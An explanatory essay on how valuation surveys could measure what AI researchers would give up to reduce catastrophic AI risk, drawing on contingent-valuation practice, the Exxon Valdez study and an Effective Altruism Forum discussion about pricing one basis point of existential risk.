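# Surveying AI experts on the value of reducing catastrophic risk

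## What a valuation survey measures

A valuation survey asks people what they would give up to obtain something that no market sells. Economists developed the method largely for environmental goods such as clean rivers and healthy coastline, and governments use the results when they weigh a policy's costs against its benefits. In principle, the same method could measure the value of lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The respondents would be AI researchers, meaning people who do or publish technical work on AI. Instead of money, they might offer months of delay, a share of research effort or a lead over competitors.

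Existing surveys of AI researchers mostly cover how likely a catastrophe is. As of December 2026, no published survey of a broad sample of AI researchers appears to include a full valuation question. Evidence about their valuations therefore has to come from partial attempts and from surveys with related aims.

### Why a probability is not a value

The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) covered a public argument that broke out in September 2026 over one such probability. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, accused the company and its rival OpenAI of recklessly racing to build systems they cannot fully control. Both were plainly alarmed, though Hubinger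 still worked at Anthropic. An onlooker could not learn from the exchange how much money, or how many months of slower progress, either of them would trade to lower the risk from 10% to 9%.

Two researchers who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% may place different values on a policy that lowers it to 9%, a reduction of one percentage point, or 100 basis points. One might think of a catastrophe mainly as the deaths of people now alive, while the other also counts the loss of every later generation and would pay far more for the same reduction. Or they might agree about the harm but disagree about the benefits of AI. A researcher who expects AI to cure the major cancers will expect a two-year delay to lead to more deaths, and may reject a policy that a colleague who expects less from AI would accept. Their valuations also depend on whether they think the policy would work. A researcher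 who thinks it would do nothing will offer nothing for it, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

A little algebra shows how small a part the probability itself plays. Take a person with wealth *w* who gets satisfaction *u(w)* from life if there is no catastrophe and *d* if there is one, and who puts the chance of catastrophe at *p*. The person's expected satisfaction is (1 − *p*) × *u(w)* + *p* × *d*. The most this person would pay for a small cut in the risk, Δ*p*, is then approximately

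Δ*p* × [*u(w)* − *d*] ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u′(w)*]

where *u′(w)* is the satisfaction that one more dollar would bring. The term *u(w)* − *d* stands for how bad the catastrophe would be, and *u′(w)* for how much the person would miss the money. The original probability enters only through 1 − *p*, because money is less use to someone who may not be around to spend it. Moving from a 10% risk to a 50% risk changes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) from 1.1 to 2. A fivefold difference in probability therefore less than doubles the payment, while *u(w)* − *d* could differ between two people by almost any factor. The formula leaves out any benefits of AI that the policy would sacrifice, and those would have to come off the total.

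Surveys that ask about likelihood already hint that researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk are only loosely tied to their other views on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that 68% of researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones from high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts, which ran that survey, conducted another in December 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.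 Those totals do not show whether the people who wanted to slow down were the ones who gave high probabilities, but no one could have predicted the almost even split from the 10% median alone.

### Paying for safety and being paid for danger

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a stated reduction in risk. Willingness to accept is the least a person would accept to bear a stated increase. The two measures are different, although they are close for small changes in the price of ordinary goods.

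The amount people would pay to get something and the amount they would accept to give it up can differ widely when everyone must share it in the same quantity, as with a coastline or the survival of the species. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains the gap partly by substitutes. If a person can buy something nearly as good elsewhere, modest compensation makes up for the loss, but if nothing else will do, the compensation has to be large. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of equal size, which widens the gap. The gap also appears in real transactions, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of surveys.

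Both explanations apply especially strongly to an AI catastrophe. Nothing substitutes for staying alive, and people can pay no more than they own but can demand any amount in compensation. A researcher with $200,000 in savings might offer $5,000 to lower the risk by one percentage point but refuse any sum to accept a one-point increase.

Whether a survey should ask about willingness to pay or willingness to accept compensation depends on who holds the rights. Asking "what would you pay to bring the risk from 10% to 9%?" treats the 10% as a given that the respondent must pay to reduce. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing the risk on everybody else might reply that the companies should pay, and that the survey should ask what compensation the public would accept. Carson concedes that, in theory, willingness to accept is the correct measure of the harm from oil spills. Practitioners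 usually ask about willingness to pay anyway, because respondents find the question more believable and because it gives the lower figure.

### What people say, what people do, and the value of a statistical life

Economists infer how much people value something either from what they do, such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages (revealed preference), or from their answers to hypothetical questions (stated preference). Real behaviour has the advantage that people live with the consequences of their choices, but the analyst has to guess what they thought the money was for.

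Coxon's resignation shows the difficulty. Coxon presumably gave something up by leaving a leading AI company, so the resignation reveals some preference. To turn that preference into a price for safety, an economist would need to know how much pay Coxon gave up and how much Coxon expected leaving to reduce the risk, and would have to separate out any other reasons for leaving. A decision to stay is just as hard to interpret. A safety specialist might stay at a company because they are indifferent to the danger or because they believe the work there reduces it.

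The standard unit for comparing such trades is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. A person who pays $1,000 to lower a risk of death by 1 in 10,000 implies a value of $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for the same cut, they spend $10 million together, and on average one fewer of them dies. The figure does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million, or could raise that sum to be saved.

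Policymakers in the United States use roughly this number, according to *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Charles I. Jones, 2025). At that rate, cutting a person's risk of death by one basis point is worth $1,000, and cutting it by a full percentage point is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Scaling the value linearly is already unreliable at that point, because most people do not have $100,000. A value that economists estimated from small risks is therefore a poor guide to what anyone could pay to remove a large one.

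Jones also gives a revealed-preference figure for a whole country. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly output to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Output per head is below $100,000, so this came to less than $4,000 per person. If it had removed the entire risk, the implied value would be at most about $1.3 million per life, far below the official $10 million. If it removed only a third of the risk, the implied value triples. The estimate therefore depends on how much people believed they were reducing the risk, which nobody observed at the time. In a stated-preference survey, the researcher can specify the reduction in the question, though respondents may not believe it.

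Applying the value of a statistical life to catastrophes raises another problem. This method counts one certain death among 10,000 people the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them die together, because the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Many people would not consider these equal, particularly if the group were all of humanity. A figure based on people's concern for their own safety also leaves out what they would pay to protect strangers or people not yet born.

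Even so, the unit helps show how much a probability alone can leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds and could revise their views. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. The study's examples of catastrophic outcomes are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower bar than human extinction. At $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The experts also rated severity, which helps, but severity ratings don't measure how much anyone would agree to give up to reduce a risk.

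### Whose money?

An AI researcher can interpret the question "What is it worth to cut the risk by one point?" in at least three ways, and the honest answer may differ by many orders of magnitude depending on the interpretation.

The personal question is how much respondents would pay out of their own income. This is willingness to pay in the strict sense, and it depends heavily on how rich the respondent is, and also on whether others will pay. A single donation of $1,000 would barely change the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a respondent who would give nothing may still care a great deal about reducing it. A survey can avoid this problem by describing a scheme in which everyone pays if it goes ahead.

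A researcher who is asked what an organisation should give up to reduce risk is advising on someone else's resources. An AI company might delay a release or move computing power from products to safety tests. The researcher then has to consider rivals, since a delay that only lets a less careful competitor take the lead may not improve safety at all. A charitable funder has different alternatives, and a researcher could sensibly recommend that it spend millions on a risk reduction to which they would personally contribute a few hundred dollars.

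How much society should pay to reduce catastrophic risk is a policy question that also involves the interests of people outside the survey. Economists can calculate an answer without surveying AI researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for instance, models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure follows from the model's assumptions about how people value consumption and survival, so it doesn't measure what AI researchers are willing to pay. Similarly, a researcher's view of the right national budget doesn't show what that researcher would personally sacrifice.

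### From an oil spill to AI researchers

Contingent valuation is the survey method that deals most directly with these problems. The interviewer describes one specific change and asks what the respondent would pay for it. The values are contingent because they hold for the scenario in the questionnaire and may not hold for another. Carson traces the idea to the economists Bowen, in 1943, and Ciriacy-Wantrup, in 1947, who saw that a well-designed survey could substitute for a vote on public goods when none was available.

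Contingent valuation became famous, and bitterly contested, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Alaska and the federal government prepared to claim damages, partly for the loss to people who would never visit the sound but cared what happened to it. Economists call the value these people put on the sound passive use value. It doesn't show up in what people buy, so revealed preference methods cannot measure it.

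The state commissioned a survey to measure it, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the method. The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire. Interviewers visited a national sample of homes and spent almost half of a 40-minute interview describing the spill, its effects on wildlife, and a plan to prevent another one over the next ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax towards the plan. The interviewer then named a sum and asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost their household that much. At $10, 67% said yes, compared with 34% at $120. One statistical model of the answers gives a median household willingness to pay of about $30 and a mean of $97. The mean is higher because a minority would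 pay a lot.

Carson writes that the national total came to about $3 billion, compared with an estimated $4 million for the recreation that visitors to the Sound had lost. Exxon sponsored research that concluded the method was unreliable. The government convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which cautiously supported the method, concluding that well-conducted studies could yield estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Economists have since carried out thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries.

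In the Alaska survey, about 30% of people first asked about paying $10 refused to pay even $5. Carson and colleagues warn against assuming that all of them were indifferent to oil spills, because some probably doubted that the escort ships would work and others thought the oil companies should pay the whole bill. A researcher who declines to pay for AI safety could have similar reasons, so a survey has to ask why people said no.

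A lower risk of AI catastrophe is like a clean Sound in that everyone would share it and nobody can buy a private portion. But it is harder to value. Respondents to the oil-spill survey could look at photographs and maps, and they were valuing the prevention of something that had already happened once. No AI catastrophe of the relevant kind has occurred, and experts disagree about how likely one is and what would prevent it.

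The Alaskan study also put its question to ordinary households. Marine biologists could help describe the damage, but their own willingness to pay counted no more than anyone else's. Why, then, ask AI researchers? In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, Sandkühler and colleagues defend asking them for forecasts. They say that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth, but that researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past progress puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people are interested in AI researchers' opinions and that researchers have an important role.

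Those arguments support asking researchers whether a safety measure would work. They don't show that researchers are better judges of how bad extinction would be or how much a faster cure for cancer is worth, and there is at least as good a case for asking the public about those. The better reason to ask researchers about value is that they will have to make many of the sacrifices. They choose what to work on, some of them decide when a system is ready for release, and a slowdown would partly be at the expense of their own careers. Knowing what they would give up, and for how much safety, would help people design measures that researchers would accept. It would also test how seriously researchers mean the probabilities they state, since they can say there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without giving anything up.

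Existing surveys do not measure this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes expert surveys as a way of getting probabilities or dates for AI milestones. Some surveys also ask what respondents want to happen. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey wanted more or much more AI safety research. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and almost four in ten thought that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Such answers show which change respondents favor, but not how much they would give up for it. A researcher who would accept a week's delay for a one-point cut in risk can answer "slower", and so can one who would accept ten years.

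## Deciding exactly what is being traded

Anyone who asks for a price has to specify what the money would buy, which is surprisingly hard for catastrophic risk. In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay for a 0.01% (one basis point) cut in existential risk. Zhang posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out where their money and careers would do the most good. The answers ranged from tens of millions of dollars to $100 trillion.

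This was a forum discussion among people who chose to comment, not a survey of AI researchers. It also covered all existential risks, including asteroids, pandemics and AI. It is useful here because several participants showed their arithmetic, so readers can see which assumption produced which number.

Commenters spent much of the discussion asking what the question meant. Economists have a checklist for avoiding this. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) recommends that a questionnaire describe the situation without the policy, what the policy would change, and how it would do so, including the timing and any uncertainty. The questionnaire should also state who pays, how often and for how long, and whether anyone can opt out. Researchers then have to check that respondents understood and believed all this.

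### Which catastrophe, and by when

Zhang defined an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently hold the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of what it could otherwise achieve. Extinction qualifies, and a permanent dictatorship could too. A plague that killed four billion people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a million deaths as an example of a catastrophic outcome, so the same plague would far exceed its standard.

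The choice matters because people disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and argued that the second would be far worse because survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would see little difference between the two. If a survey asks about "mass death or extinction" as a single outcome, a respondent who agrees with Parfit may offer money almost entirely to reduce the risk of extinction, and the analyst cannot tell how much of the combined risk the respondent thinks is extinction.

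Zhang first considered setting the threshold at 90%, but a commenter pointed out that humanity could fall more than 99% short of its potential and still have a very long and extremely good future. Lowering the threshold to 50% reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. To apply the definition, respondents need a view on what the best possible future is, a moral question that knowledge of AI does little to answer. One commenter proposed a simpler case in which a giant asteroid has a 0.01% chance of hitting Earth and killing everyone, nobody else will notice it in time, and a funder can pay to deflect it. Respondents could then say in a separate question how bad they think other disasters are compared with extinction.

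Surveys of AI researchers have tended to ask about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts gave each participant one of three versions of this question. The first asked about the chance that future AI advances would cause this outcome, the second asked only about cases where humans cannot control advanced AI systems, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. Depending on the version, from 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. The wording could have a much larger effect on how much respondents would pay to reduce the risk. A researcher who mainly fears that a government will use obedient AI to rule forever would pay to reduce the general risk, but might pay nothing to reduce the risk of losing control.

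Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Assuming the risk is the same each year, Hubinger's figure comes to about 1% a year and Williams's to about 33%, but Irving's can't be converted without knowing the period.

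Zhang's question also had no time limit until a commenter asked about it and Zhang suggested the next 100 years. A time limit affects the price partly because many people give less weight to distant harms. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner's discount rate for future welfare affects the payment much less when extinction is an immediate threat than when it would come in a century.

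### The starting risk

Many AI researchers don't believe the starting figure in a cut "from 10% to 9%". In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the estimates in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were 1% at the lower quartile, 10% at the median and 25% at the upper quartile. Portfolio gives the mean as about 18%. If a questionnaire tells everyone to assume a 10% risk, about a quarter of the sample has to imagine a risk at least ten times as large as their own estimate, and another quarter has to imagine one less than half as large.

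Johnston and colleagues warn that respondents can adjust the stated risks to fit their own beliefs without telling anyone. Suppose an AI researcher who believes the risk is 1% reads "from 10% to 9%", takes it to mean that the policy removes a tenth of the danger, and offers $500. The analyst records $500 for a full percentage point, but the researcher offered it for a fall from 1% to 0.9%, a tenth of a point. The recorded value per point is therefore too low by a factor of ten.

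One commenter on Zhang's question preferred to describe a policy by the proportion of the risk it removes. That makes each respondent's starting estimate even more important, because removing a tenth of the risk means a cut of 10 basis points for someone who starts at 1% and 250 basis points for someone who starts at 25%. It is safer to ask respondents for their own estimate and then offer everyone the same absolute cut. The cut has to be small, since a full percentage point would eliminate all the risk for a respondent who starts at 1%.

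An estimate of the starting risk also includes a guess about what governments and companies will do anyway. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe when they assumed business as usual, but only five when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. A respondent who expects those mitigations starts from a lower risk, and may also think the policy in the survey would duplicate them.

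Dangers other than AI can also change the answer, at least for people who care about the long-term future. A commenter on Zhang's question observed that cutting the risk from 0.02% a year to 0.01% is much more valuable than the same cut from a high starting risk. If those rates last, the average wait for a catastrophe doubles from 5,000 years to 10,000. Cutting the risk from 3.01% a year to 3% is also a reduction of one basis point, but it lengthens the wait by only about 40 days. A researcher who expects nuclear war or engineered disease to destroy humanity soon therefore has less reason to pay for AI safety than one who expects little risk to remain if AI goes well.

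Even the asteroid example is slightly imprecise. If other dangers have a 50% chance of destroying humanity regardless, deflecting an asteroid with a 0.01% chance of hitting lowers the total risk by only half a basis point.

### How sure the reduction is, and who pays

A programme that is certain to remove one basis point of risk has the same expected effect as one that has a 10% chance of removing ten and otherwise does nothing, but many people would not pay the same for both. Johnston and colleagues report that when questionnaires treat risky outcomes as certain, the resulting values can differ from what people would pay if they took the uncertainty into account. Leaving the uncertainty unstated is also a mistake, because a sceptical respondent then discounts the benefit by an amount the analyst doesn't know.

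Zhang dealt with this by asking for "resilient" estimates, meaning ones that further scrutiny would be unlikely to overturn. A commenter asked whether Zhang, who was willing to pay about $100 million for a basis point, would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of one. Zhang agreed in principle but doubted that anyone could estimate such a small effect robustly.

Zhang did specify that the payer was an organisation committed to effective altruism and not too short of cash, such as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Without that detail, respondents could interpret a sum like $100 million differently depending on who they pictured paying it. The US government could raise that much with a tax of less than a dollar per household, which people would barely notice. But the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on such risks, had spent less than $6 million in its history, according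 to one commenter.

The payment schedule can matter as much as who pays. A tax of $1,000 a year for 30 years costs a household about $19,600 in today's money at a 3% interest rate, compared with $1,000 for a single payment. If the payment is voluntary, some people will offer less than the reduction is worth to them and hope that others make up the difference.

### Where the forum's figures came from

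Zhang thought effective altruists should fund work that would remove a basis point of risk for about $100 million, and perhaps for up to about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At about $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding the work itself but favoured research and seed money. Far above $10 billion, Zhang was against funding it. Zhang reached these figures more by judgement than calculation, starting from one unnamed project that people had recently come round to supporting, then adjusting for possible bias and for how much money might become available in future. Zhang later warned others against relying on the figures.

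Other participants calculated a figure from stated assumptions:

| Answer for one basis point | Calculation | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| $34 million to $340 million | 800,000 lives × $4,250, divided by 100 or by 10 | Grants to reduce existential risk do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants |
| $3.5 billion | 700,000 lives × $5,000 | Only present lives count, at what a very effective charity spends to save one |
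| $70 billion | 0.0001 × 7 billion people × $5,000 a year ÷ 0.05 | Future years count, with a 5% discount rate |
| $333 billion | 0.0001 × 10 billion people × $10,000 a year ÷ 0.03 | More people, a higher yearly value and a 3% discount rate |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001 × 10 billion people × $10,000 a year ÷ 0.0001 | The discount rate falls to 0.01% |

The commenter behind the lowest range admitted to using a "wrong method", because it assumed the conclusion. With 8 billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk means 800,000 expected deaths. Saving that many lives through good global health charities, at $4,250 each, would cost $3.4 billion. The commenter then borrowed another person's expectation that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar, and divided the $3.4 billion by 100 and by 10 to get the two ends of the range. But someone pricing a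 basis point needs to find out how much good those grants do. And if part of their advantage comes from protecting future generations, each dollar saves fewer present lives than the commenter assumed, so a basis point costs more.

Before that division, the result is almost the same as the $3.5 billion in the next row, which uses 7 billion people and $5,000 a life. The two answers are far apart even though they share nearly all their inputs. The lower one is a guess at the cost of reducing risk by a basis point, while the higher one tries to estimate the value of that reduction.

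Even the higher figure is based on the cost of saving a life. A charity may be able to save a life for $5,000, but that doesn't mean the life is worth only $5,000 to the person living it. At $10 million each, roughly the value of a statistical life that American policymakers use, the same 700,000 deaths come to $7 trillion. Applying an American figure to the whole world is too generous, since people in poorer countries can afford to pay much less for their own safety. Still, changing only the dollar value of a life from $5,000 to $10 million multiplies the total by 2,000.

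The three largest answers use the same formula. If *N* people are alive at any time, a year of life is worth *X* dollars, and value falls by a fraction *d* with each year of delay, the whole future is worth about *N* × *X* ÷ *d*. One basis point is worth a ten-thousandth of that. The $70 billion answer assumes the same 7 billion people as the $3.5 billion answer, but it values one year of life, rather than a whole life, at $5,000. It is 20 times larger because, at a 5% discount rate, an endless series of years is worth 20 times as much as one year.

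Similarly, changing only the discount rate, from 3% to 0.01%, multiplies the value by 300, from $333 billion to $100 trillion. A person might choose a high rate because they care less about people in the future, or because they expect some yearly risk of extinction that nobody can prevent. The commenter suggested the low rate for a central planner of the whole world, who would hardly discount future people at all. Someone else objected that the model helps little because it is so unrealistic to assume the population stays the same size forever. The commenter didn't disagree, but thought the model gave a minimum for the value of the future, since the population could grow.

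An AI researcher could hold any of these views about future people. If the survey doesn't ask which one, the analyst will see a spread of prices and may mistake a disagreement about ethics for one about AI.

### The next basis point and the whole risk

The commenters estimated that the effective altruism movement had at most about $50 billion in 2021, so it could never have paid $100 trillion for anything. The longest dispute on the page was about how to interpret that gap. It began when Zhang cited a grantmaker's figure of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. The figure puzzled Zhang, who believed that funders were turning down projects that would reduce risk much more cheaply.

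A commenter replied that total willingness to pay is different from what an extra dollar can achieve. People often pay only a small part of what they would be willing to pay for transport or health care. Zhang answered with the textbook rule that a buyer should keep spending until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. Anyone who values the world at $200 trillion should therefore keep buying until a basis point of risk reduction costs $20 billion. The commenter pointed out that the movement would run out of money long before then. In many models, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of the funds each year, perhaps 3% to 5%, and that share would not rise if saving the world meant saving the galaxy too.

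Zhang then clarified that the question was about how to spend the money the movement had, and saw little sense in imagining what a central planner of the world would do. Answers to that question don't measure how much anyone values survival, because the most a funder with a fixed budget should pay for a basis point of risk reduction depends on what else the money could do. A researcher might say $100 million because other safety projects offer a basis point at that price, while believing that the reduction is worth a thousand times as much.

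One reply approached the problem by imagining losses. The commenter assumed that the movement had $50 billion and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 10%. If the movement lost $2 billion, the risk would rise to 10.13%, and if it lost everything, to 17%. Dividing $2 billion by 13 basis points gives about $154 million each, which was the commenter's answer. The commenter also guessed the risk after losses of $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion, and those guesses imply a different price for each slice of the budget:

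| Money lost | Rise in risk | Money per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | 0.13 points | $154 million |
| Next $3 billion | 0.22 points | $136 million |
| Next $5 billion | 0.45 points | $111 million |
| Next $10 billion | 1.2 points | $83 million |
| Last $30 billion | 5 points | $60 million |

A sensible funder gives up its least effective projects first, so the early losses do less harm per dollar. Over the whole $50 billion, the average is about $71 million per basis point, less than half the figure for the first $2 billion. These numbers are all one person's guesses, but they show that even a respondent with settled views could reasonably give at least two answers to a question about "the cost of reducing risk by one basis point". The average describes what the commenter expected the whole $50 billion to buy, while the figure for the first $2 billion is the one to use when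 deciding whether to spend slightly more or less.

The payer's side has a similar problem, because people who have already given up a lot of money feel each further dollar more. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk, or 1,000 basis points. That is an average of at least 0.07% of consumption per basis point, which may not be what the planner would give up to remove just one.

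A simplified planner shows why this is misleading. Let survival be worth *v* and extinction zero, and suppose that giving up a share *t* of consumption changes the value of survival to *v* + ln(1 − *t*), so that every halving of consumption hurts equally. The most this planner would pay to raise the chance of survival from 90% to *q* is the *t* that solves

*q* × [*v* + ln(1 − *t*)] = 0.9 × *v*

If the planner would give up 70% of consumption to make survival certain, *v* is about 12. The same planner would pay about 0.13% of consumption for the first basis point of risk reduction, but only about 0.03% for the last, after giving up most of its consumption. Multiplying the price of the first basis point by 1,000 gives more than 130% of consumption, which nobody could pay. Researchers therefore can't estimate the value of eliminating the whole risk by multiplying survey answers about a small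 reduction, or estimate the value of a small reduction by dividing answers about the whole risk.

### A more exact version

Zhang asks people to advise a funder, so they have to guess what else the funder could buy. A survey of AI researchers can avoid this by asking about their own household's money. It can also ask about extinction alone, and cover permanent loss of control and disasters with survivors in separate questions. Most respondents can expect to live another 30 years, so they have a personal stake in a period of that length.

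If risks were given as odds out of 10,000, a change of one basis point would be one whole unit, which a grid of 10,000 squares could show. Johnston and colleagues list grids among the methods that have worked for explaining risks. They also recommend at least four to six focus groups before a typical survey, and more when the good is unfamiliar, as a one-basis-point change in extinction risk is.

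The survey would first ask respondents for their own estimate of the risk, assuming the laws and safety measures they expect without the new programme. For someone who answers 10%, the valuation question could then read:

> You put the chance that AI will kill every human being before 1 January 2057 at 1,000 in 10,000. Imagine a vote on a new programme of safety inspections for the most advanced AI systems. The programme would certainly lower this chance to 999 in 10,000. It would not affect any other danger or delay any benefit of AI. If it goes ahead, every household in your country must pay the same one-off tax in 2027. If it does not, nobody will pay and the chance will stay at 1,000 in 10,000. Considering your household's income and what else you would do with the money, what is the highest tax at which you would vote for the programme?

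## Choosing the respondents and reaching them

The price a survey finds for a basis point of risk will depend on who answers. "AI experts" could mean people who publish at technical conferences, staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems, specialists in AI safety, or experts in AI policy. These groups know different things, and some are much easier to find than others.

### What each group knows

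Conference authors are the easiest to sample, because their names are public and their papers often give an email address. They know how AI systems work and how fast their own fields have progressed, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to Sandkühler and colleagues. Many respondents would therefore be estimating the value of avoiding a catastrophe they had hardly considered.

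The choice of conference can also affect the results. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how much their outlooks differed. People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI mostly did no technical work and were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence thought the field should return to that goal. The other two groups were published Greek researchers and 100 of the most cited authors in AI. An average across all four depends partly on how many people from each group replied. The differences may be smaller among technical researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 2057 as machine-learning researchers' median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, while a separate survey that year found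 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

Staff at frontier AI companies can see systems that nobody outside has used, and they know what a delay would disrupt. But nobody publishes a list of these staff, so researchers tend to rely on personal contacts. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covered the series. Palisade acknowledged that the sample was unrepresentative because it had approached people it knew, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were over-represented.

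Safety specialists are best placed to judge what a safety programme could achieve. But many of them chose the work because they thought the danger was great, so their average cannot represent the whole field. Sandkühler and colleagues summarise a 2022 exercise in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events).

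The views of a self-selected audience can differ even more from those of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. In 2023, AI researchers' median answer to nearly the same question was 5%. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

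Policy experts know more about which measures a government could pass and enforce. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on AI's future, and almost 70% thought frontier AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. That kind of knowledge is useful for judging whether a government could make those companies accept safety inspections, but it is little help in judging whether the inspections would lower the risk by one basis point.

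### Do experts have authority over values?

Technical knowledge helps a person judge whether a safety measure would work, but a professor of machine learning has no more authority than a nurse on how much safety is worth.

Researchers are also not the people most exposed to AI risks. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, though they assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If policy were based on researchers' valuations, a small profession would decide how much danger everyone else should live with. That profession is also overwhelmingly male. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men.

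Those who favour asking experts can reply that people cannot value a trade they don't understand. A member of the public may picture a six-month delay as six months without a better chatbot, while a researcher may know that it would hold up a drug-discovery project or give a safety team time to finish its tests. The member of the public would then be valuing a different trade from the one the survey asks about.

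This is a good reason to consult experts, but it rests on their knowledge of facts, which they can pass on. A questionnaire for the public can explain what a delay would probably hold up and what the safety team would do with the time. Experts' factual judgement also has limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that they have no track record of predicting human-level AI, which makes their calibration hard to check. In a 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts were much closer to the superforecasters, who have a talent for forecasting but no special training in AI, than to the public.

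An experiment could show how much of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from differences in information. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A survey team could give a random half of a public sample the experts' account of what a policy would achieve and what it would delay, then ask everyone for a price. If the informed half gave prices close to the experts', the original gap was mostly about facts. If the gap persisted, it would seem that either the two groups want different things or the public did not believe the account. Technical knowledge would then be no reason to prefer the experts' answer, especially if the two groups want different things.

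Researchers' valuations are still useful as evidence of what researchers themselves think. A team at University College London took this view of its own survey, which asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were valuable for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not for making predictions. Likewise, a price from AI researchers can show what they would accept without settling what a country ought to pay.

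### How AI Impacts found its respondents

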